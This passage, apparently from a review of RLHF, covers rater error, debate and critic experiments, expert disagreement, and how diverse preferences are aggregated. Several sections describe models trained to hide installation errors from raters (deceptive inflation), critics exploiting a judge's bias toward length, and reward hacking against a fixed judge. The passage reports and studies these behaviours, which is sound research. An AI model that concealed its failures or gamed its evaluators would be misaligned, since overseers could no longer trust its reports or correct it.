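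Better raters can restore the correct ranking of the models. If they accepted half as many wrong answers from each, the more accurate model would lead by 74.4% to 69.6%. But they have to be good at catching convincing errors. In this example, raters prefer the less accurate model whenever the share of its errors they catch is less than three quarters of the share they catch of the other model's errors. Even raters who caught 90% of the plain errors and 67% of the convincing ones would prefer the less accurate model, by 73.2% to 73.0%. Raters chosen for their accuracy on an untrained model's answers may therefore be less useful than their test scores suggest.

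### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some errors don't appear in what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can install a package normally, so that any error appears in the log, install it with error messages switched off, or not install it at all. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the assistant never attempted it.

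Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, leaving the package alone is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. A rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, and so values that log at −3.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
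| Leaves the package alone | 0 | −3 |
| Installs it normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater reasons sensibly, but from a belief that training has made out of date. Before training, perhaps half of all silent logs concealed a failure. Afterwards nearly all of them do, because the assistant has changed. An expert who read the same log would have the same problem.

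A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once the rater thinks that more than two thirds of silent logs conceal a failure. But suspicion causes a problem of its own. Suppose the rater thinks that 90% of silent logs conceal a failure, and the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The assistant should leave the package alone, which is worth 0, but the rater values the resulting silent log at −5.4. Installing the package normally is worth −3 on average, and the rater also values it at −3, so training teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to avoid suspicion.

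Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with the best behaviour, deceptive inflation raises both E⁺ and J_obs, so the assistant looks better by misleading the rater. Overjustification lowers both E⁻ and J, so the assistant corrects the rater's low opinion but does the task worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

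They prove that if training favours behaviour that is not truly the best, at least one of these failures must occur. Such behaviour has a higher J_obs than the best behaviour because it looks better, but a lower J because it is worse. J_obs − J is therefore larger, and by the equation above, this is possible only if E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down.

The proof assumes a single rater with fixed values who chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the value the rater expects from what is visible. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value while treating the rater as someone who saw everything. Most of these assumptions are generous, since real raters are less consistent and real data are limited. The theorem does not imply that partial views always cause harm,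 because the behaviour that looks best may also be the best.

Giving the rater more information fixes the problem directly. If the rater can open a complete error log, they can see that a hidden failure is worth −6, and normal installation scores higher. With a full view and enough comparisons, the rater's choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. Where fully inspecting every answer is too expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few complete checks with many cheap ones.

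Developers could also leave raters with a partial view and account for it in training. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, a version given exactly what the rater could see and believed found the best behaviour in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two outcomes, however many comparisons are collected. In practice, developers also don't know what each rater believes about the things the rater cannot see, but Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about those beliefs do little damage if the choices leave no such ambiguity.

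### Model-written critiques

A complete log may run to thousands of lines, so a rater with access to all the evidence may still miss the important part. Another model can search for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, these critiques were preferred to human critiques in 63% of comparisons. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. In ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", the critics found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

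The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct program. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out the critic's false alarms. This was useful for training data, but it suggests that the teams could find few errors the critic had missed.

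### One adviser or two opposing ones

A rater who cannot check a critique has to decide whether to believe it. Debate tries to make this easier by having two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about a passage that the judge could not read in full. The debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But when judges heard from a single adviser, they agreed more often with a more capable one and became less accurate.

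Debate's advantage there may have come partly from quotations, which let the debaters show the judge evidence from the hidden passage. A complete log would help Lang and colleagues' rater in a similar way. More recent experiments have tested debate on questions where people already hold opinions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with AI. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half of the time. In both formats, the AI had sources to cite and participants could ask questions.

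Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. The adviser often persuaded participants, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who started out wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but those who started out right kept their answer only 49% of the time when it was wrong. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. For sceptics, debate's lead over the adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

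In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half held a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant read or took part in one exchange, either a debate or a discussion with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a discussion.

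Debate improved accuracy by a large amount, but final accuracy was still not much better than guessing between two answers. The two groups also started from different levels and were fairly small (the percentages imply 92 people for debate and 80 for the adviser), so the nine-point difference in final accuracy is weak evidence by itself. The main evidence for debate is the improvement within the debate group, which agrees with the earlier experiment.

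Combining judgements helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read a debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the question afterwards added nothing. Across all participants who had read a debate on the question itself, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements. A developer could therefore train only on confident judgements, although this would discard most of the ratings on the hardest questions.

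### When the adviser is usually right

In both of these experiments, trusting the single adviser was no better than tossing a coin. Real assistants are right much more often, so deferring to them is reasonable and harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model answered three of the four questions correctly.

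Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. This group did better when the model was wrong, but it moved less towards the model's answer in general and improved no more overall than the other half. The chance of a £6 bonus made no measurable difference either.

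More time for research does not necessarily help. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from a model and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who starts out believing that a model is usually right may look for pages that support its answers, and on most topics such pages are easy to find.

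These results set a higher standard for assisted raters, who have to do better than both unaided people and the assistant alone. If they do no better than the assistant, the developer could use its verdict directly, and the human rating would give a false impression of independent control.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers met this standard for a time by using people only where the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether sentences written by the Gemini model were factually accurate. High-quality raters had already settled the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences, which assumes that careful experts agree on such labels. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters from Prolific and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several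 raters.

On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers sent those sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict for the others, the combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either alone.

They then tested which parts of the AI's work to show people who judged these uncertain sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Only showing them the search results together with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was correct shows why.

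| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The AI's verdict with reasoning persuaded raters whether or not it was correct, so its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters still had to decide what the quotations proved. Raters shown two opposing analyses, as in a short debate, did about as well as without help and may have ignored both. Majority verdicts from people who saw quotations brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

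The advantage did not last into a later round, when the more practised pool of raters reached 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Some of that gain may reflect who chose to return, but it is larger than the gain from any form of assistance in the earlier round. Quotations no longer made a difference to these raters, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Experience therefore improves raters on a task like this one, where they can look up the facts. A company that adds an assistant has to keep testing whether its raters still need it.

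### When a critic helps, and when it exploits the judge

Experiments with AI judges add detail about when assistance helps, though they cannot show how people would react. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the solver defend its own work. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge did not reject noticeably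 more correct solutions. In the earlier illustration, lowering both false-positive rates by ten points would put the more accurate model ahead again, by 75.9% to 75.2%.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and once it had spoken, the judge checked solutions much less often and simply reported the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it knows more than the judge and the judge checks its claims. In the five pairings, these two conditions were always both present or both absent, so their effects can't be separated. But they fit the human results, in which raters benefited from quotations they could assess and lost accuracy when they relied on a mistaken verdict. A developer can test for both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. A second round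 of argument did not help in any pairing, so a single critique may be enough and would take raters less time.

These experiments all test assistance on answers that a model has already written. In training, the model adapts to what the assisted judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, which stayed fixed. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also acted as a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

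Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The added stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

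The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote much longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Penalties for exceeding a limit of at most 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues believe that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them. Human raters are unlikely to have exactly the same bias towards length, but training a critic to win their approval would still reward whatever persuades them.

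## Expert disagreement and diverse rater pools

Most experiments on assisted raters used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell who was right. But there is no answer key for how an assistant should reply to someone who mentions suicide. A developer might hire people with professional training for such questions, or collect ratings from many kinds of people so that the ratings don't reflect only one group's taste. Either way, the developer must decide what to do when the new raters disagree.

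### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts agree about mental health advice in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts describing problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, the likelihood of harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer acknowledged an AI's limits. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

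The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variation between answers, V_raters is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is all other variation, such as two raters favouring different answers. An ICC of 1 means raters give identical scores. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, so their agreement was poor on all eight factors.

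The raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points for each), then about self-harm (0.57), and least about ADHD (0.46). These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but disagreement was greatest on the subjects where a bad answer could do the most damage.

Averaging makes ratings more stable. If one rater has a given ICC, the average of k such raters has

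ICC_k = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

Across all factors, the ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. For the average of nine, it would pass 0.75, which is excellent by the same convention. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports similar figures for 15 experts who rated simulated counselling sessions. Their ICC ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 for single raters and from 0.30 to 0.84 for averages, although the figures for averages assume that all 15 experts rated every session, when only 8 to 10 did. Averaging more raters makes the score easier to reproduce, but the average may not match what any of the experts believes.

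Interviews with the psychiatrists suggest that this was the case here. The first began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong in another. On boundaries, the third gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the first was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third's average score for boundaries was 2.1 and the first's was 3.8, so their average of about 3 would describe neither view.

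Some of this disagreement matters less for RLHF than the ICC suggests. The ICC counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, but strictness doesn't affect which of two answers a rater chooses, so a strict and a lenient psychiatrist could make identical choices. Jafari and colleagues did not collect comparisons, so nobody knows how often their psychiatrists would have made the same choices. On boundaries, the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, which reveals almost nothing about which answers that person would have chosen. The ICC also falls when all the answers are of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect.

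Three people are also too few to represent psychiatry. Their ratings of 360 answers show precisely how these three disagree, but a fourth psychiatrist might have agreed with any of them or with none. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so some apparent differences in outlook may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for others to repeat it.

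### Experts who agreed

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement on a similar subject. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists. The three clinicians rating each conversation all agreed in 75% of cases, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the others.

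These clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety when needed. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The form also had a rule for the question that had divided the psychiatrists: a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI counts as "suboptimal", with a low potential for harm. A clinician who considers such a reminder essential can apply this rule without agreeing with it. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which developed the form, so their views may have been more alike from the start.

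Jafari and colleagues avoided longer training because they thought it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Such conformity would be a problem if a company wanted to learn what psychiatrists think, but not if it wanted them to apply its policy.

Agreement also varies with the question, even within one panel. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how models behaved over many days of conversation. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.82 for how far a model had come in recognising the delusion, but 0.37 for emotional support and 0.28 for psychoeducation. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar spread for two clinically trained experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 on whether an answer soothed the user and 0.40 on whether it endorsed what the user said. With so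 few ratings, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement is the closest of these qualities to sycophancy, so experts may be least consistent on the judgement developers most need.

One of the psychiatrists told the interviewers, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrist added that an answer could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater has to imagine who will receive it. Describing the user in more detail would remove that source of disagreement without changing any rater's clinical outlook.

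### Collecting ratings from more kinds of people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants described their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose, often controversial ones. They scored answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and the dataset links each score to the rater's profile. The group still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone wrote in English.

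Different groups preferred different models. One model ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger groups generally chose better, and groups made up only of men chose models that other people liked less. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared among the answers, usually alongside three others.

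A diverse pool of raters helps little if the responses they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, raters can't express a preference for one that draws on faith.

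The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and personal autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four answers produced in the usual way included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

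They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to use such data after collecting it. Its system, which identifies toxic online comments, learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of the "jury", for example six women and six men, or more members of the groups that a comment might target. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages each jury's predicted ratings and takes the median of those averages.

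Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Their choices changed 14% of the system's classifications. The composition of a jury therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because there is no independent standard for judging a disputed comment. The proposal's main advantage is that somebody has to choose the jury openly, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

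### What a different pool does to the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven small language models on equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Answers scored 5.0 points higher on "emotional awareness" when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 4.7 points higher when they were trained on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

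Changing the pool therefore changes the model, and the effect was consistent across the seven models. It is less clear whether the change is an improvement, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores may match some groups' judgments of emotional awareness better than others'. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so they probably had a different standard. A model trained on their ratings might do better by that standard and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini.

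How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than who gave them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for majority votes and 3.9 for answers on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging the ratings for each answer, which doesn't preserve disagreement either, worked almost as well (22.9 points). Majority votes may have done worse because they ignore how far the outvoted raters were from the rest. Requiring full agreement left much less to train on, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

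Zhang and colleagues also trained models, but used an AI judge instead of human raters to pick the answers that best fitted a given value. Training on ordinary sets of answers barely moved the models towards that value, but with deliberately varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers and does not measure what a diverse pool of people would add.

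### Why a representative pool can still mislead

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for students with low incomes. The others may need this information to afford college at all. Suppose answer A leaves out the grants and answer B explains them, and that the raters match the users exactly:

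| Group | Share | Value of A minus value of B | How often a member picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off students | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Low-income students | 30% | −5 | 0.7% |
| All students | 100% | −0.8 on average | 51.4% |

The percentages in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry formula. B is better on average by 0.8, but A wins 51.4% of the pooled comparisons (0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7%), so the reward model scores A 0.055 points higher than B. Under the strongest pressure considered earlier (β = 50), a model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving A 94% of the time.

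Adding more raters of the same mix doesn't help. With 1,000 comparisons, B has about a one in five chance of winning by luck, and with 10,000 only about one in 300. Tests on held-out ratings would not reveal the problem either, because those ratings come from the same people, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out about biases in general.

Here too, comparisons record little about the strength of a preference. Low-income students already pick B 99.3% of the time, so if B mattered ten times as much to them, the pooled share for A would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%. The share would also be 51.4% if every student preferred A by just 0.055 points, and A would then be the better answer. No calculation on the pooled comparisons can distinguish that population from one in which low-income students strongly prefer B.

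Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rating but is invisible to the reward model "hidden context". Here it is the rater's income. It can also be the instruction a rater received, as when Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are combined in one dataset. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a score borrowed from a voting rule:

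BC(a) = average, over all answers b, of the probability that a random rater prefers a to b

An answer's rank therefore depends on how often it wins comparisons, and only indirectly on how much people gain from it. Pooling is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, because the Borda count then gives the same order as average value. Pooling can give the wrong order when hidden context affects the value of some answers much more than others. For example, a person's income strongly affects how useful information about grants is to them.

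The ranking can also depend on which other answers the raters saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers. Half of the raters value them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average (5, compared with 4.5 and 4). If the third answer makes up 2% of those shown to raters, training favours the second, but at 4% it favours the first, even with unlimited data. A developer who generates a few more answers of one kind could change the result without noticing.

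Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants B to beat A can pick even terrible answers over A to lower A's count. Paid workers with no stake in the result have little reason to do this, but users or activists who know their ratings shape an assistant might.

### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They define distortion as

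distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

taken for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability sigmoid(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, which has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.)

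The college example fits this scheme with s = 5. Well-off students value A at 0.2 and B at 0, and low-income students value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of about 2.1 in this case. The general results, for unlimited comparisons and large s, are:

| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay near the starting model |
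|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about s, at most of order s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any limit for some ways of choosing the pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

Nash learning trains a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any rival model's. Its guarantee is much better than RLHF's, and no method can improve on it in general when each person makes only one comparison. But it would also choose A for the college assistant, because A wins 51.4% of the time. For s = 5, the exact lower bound is 2.5, so for some population of users every method loses at least 60% of the achievable value.

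These are worst cases, and results in real populations may be much better. The bounds also take average utility as the target, which requires weighing one person's gain against another's. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote would not consider the choice of A a mistake.

### Modelling the range of views

A reward model could predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a mean μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of a beating b is

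P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns developers that something hidden is affecting the ratings. When the researchers trained on Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons alone, the visible text accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores. When they combined the two, this fell to 53%, although nobody had told the model that the data mixed two instructions. Judging answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model less likely to favour unsafe ones, with little loss in its ability to recognise helpful ones.

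A rule this cautious gives great influence to anyone with a strong objection. That would help the low-income students, but it would equally help a small group that wanted the assistant never to mention a subject. With only two answers and anonymous ratings, the data consist of a single percentage, which is not enough to infer how strongly each group feels.

Recording who gave each rating helps with this. If every student compared A and B twice, independently, 28% would choose differently the second time. If all students had the same slight preference for A, 50% would. Two ratings per student are therefore enough to show that the students disagree with one another. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of comparisons by the same person allows an approximate correction. A more exact and data-efficient solution requires a separate reward model for each type of user, which takes more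 computation and storage.

Developers could also ask raters directly how much an answer matters, as PRISM's slider partly does. But one person may mean by 80 what another means by 60, and people who want more influence can move the slider to the end. Ghafouri and colleagues compared near-identical exchanges in PRISM and found that some scores reflect no settled view.

### Weighting groups

If a developer knows which raters have low incomes, it can give their choices more weight. In the college example, a weight of 1.1 is enough to make B win. But the right weight is hard to know beforehand. If the developer doubled these raters' weight on every question, B would also win when they preferred it by only 2 points, even though A would then be better by 0.1 on average.

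Coyne notes that giving a minority extra weight makes little sense if raters are only meant to apply the designers' views, but may be justified if the raters speak for a community or have authority of their own. Someone still has to decide which groups count. Income matters for grants and religion might matter for advice about grief, but a dataset may record neither.

Group membership is also a poor guide to what a person thinks. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33 to 0.44. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues model individual raters. They predicted each rater's judgements with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier. Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group would be cheaper than recruiting people, but *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites several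 studies in which such instructions changed models' judgements unevenly and did not always bring them closer to people's.

### Personalising the assistant

The assistant could also learn what each user prefers. Well-off students would get answer A and low-income students would get B, so each group would get the answer it prefers. Since no model in PRISM was the favourite of even half the participants, the possible gain is large. But personalising requires many ratings from each person. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which is more than most users would be willing to make. Personalising also means storing sensitive information, such as a student's family income.

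More seriously, personalisation makes each user the rater of answers to their own questions again. Suppose raters in a diverse pool choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief 48% of the time, while the user chooses it 60% of the time. In the earlier example, strong training (β = 10) on the pool's ratings would reduce agreement from 30% to 16%, but training on the user's own ratings would raise it to 96%. Personalisation removes the pool's check on the user's bias. None of the work on diverse pools described here measures how often this happens, but the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that took their side give reason to expect it.

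Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when they want an assistant to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Shirali and colleagues suggest keeping one shared model when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer could let users choose whether condolences mention God, but not what the assistant says about whether vaccines work or whether the user treated a friend fairly. Many cases are less clear. The psychiatrists disagreed over whether an AI must state that it isn't a professional. This could be a matter of taste or of safety, but if developers treat it as taste, the users who most need the reminder could switch it off.

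### Keeping disagreement visible

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers stop averaging ratings in ways that hide disagreement. Experts would state their clinical outlook before they start, and the dataset would record the rater's outlook with each rating. Developers would publish how well their raters agreed, combine ratings only on factors where agreement was adequate, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour.

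This takes few resources and would let outsiders see whose judgement an assistant follows. A crisis line could then choose ratings from experts whose outlook suits its callers. The choice is harder for a general assistant, which doesn't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and has to reply before any expert can review the case. Caution can also harm users, since someone with no access to a therapist may lose their only support if the assistant ends every difficult conversation by referring them elsewhere.

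## Arguments that approval cannot be repaired by raters alone

If a rater's verdict matched the target on every answer a model could produce, and a reward model copied those verdicts perfectly, approval would be a sound objective, because maximising it would also maximise the target. Critics and defenders of RLHF can both accept this, but they disagree about whether any rater a company could hire, train and assist comes close enough. This section presents four arguments that no such rater does.

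### Optimisation finds the errors that remain

The best-developed argument concerns strong optimisation pressure:

1. Any objective that people can write down or teach leaves out something they care about.
2. Strong optimisation sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out if this gains more of what it rewards.
3. Strong optimisation of approval therefore eventually does more harm than good.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) supports the premise that rewards are incomplete by comparing them to contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and perfect reward specification is likewise "routinely not possible". Better raters leave out less. If raters open links, for instance, training can reward links that work. But the argument still holds if the raters leave out even one thing that matters.

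Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how an omission can become costly. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a system optimises a proxy that contains only some of them. One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, but attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, and nothing can fall below zero:

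| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Beyond the best point, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement.

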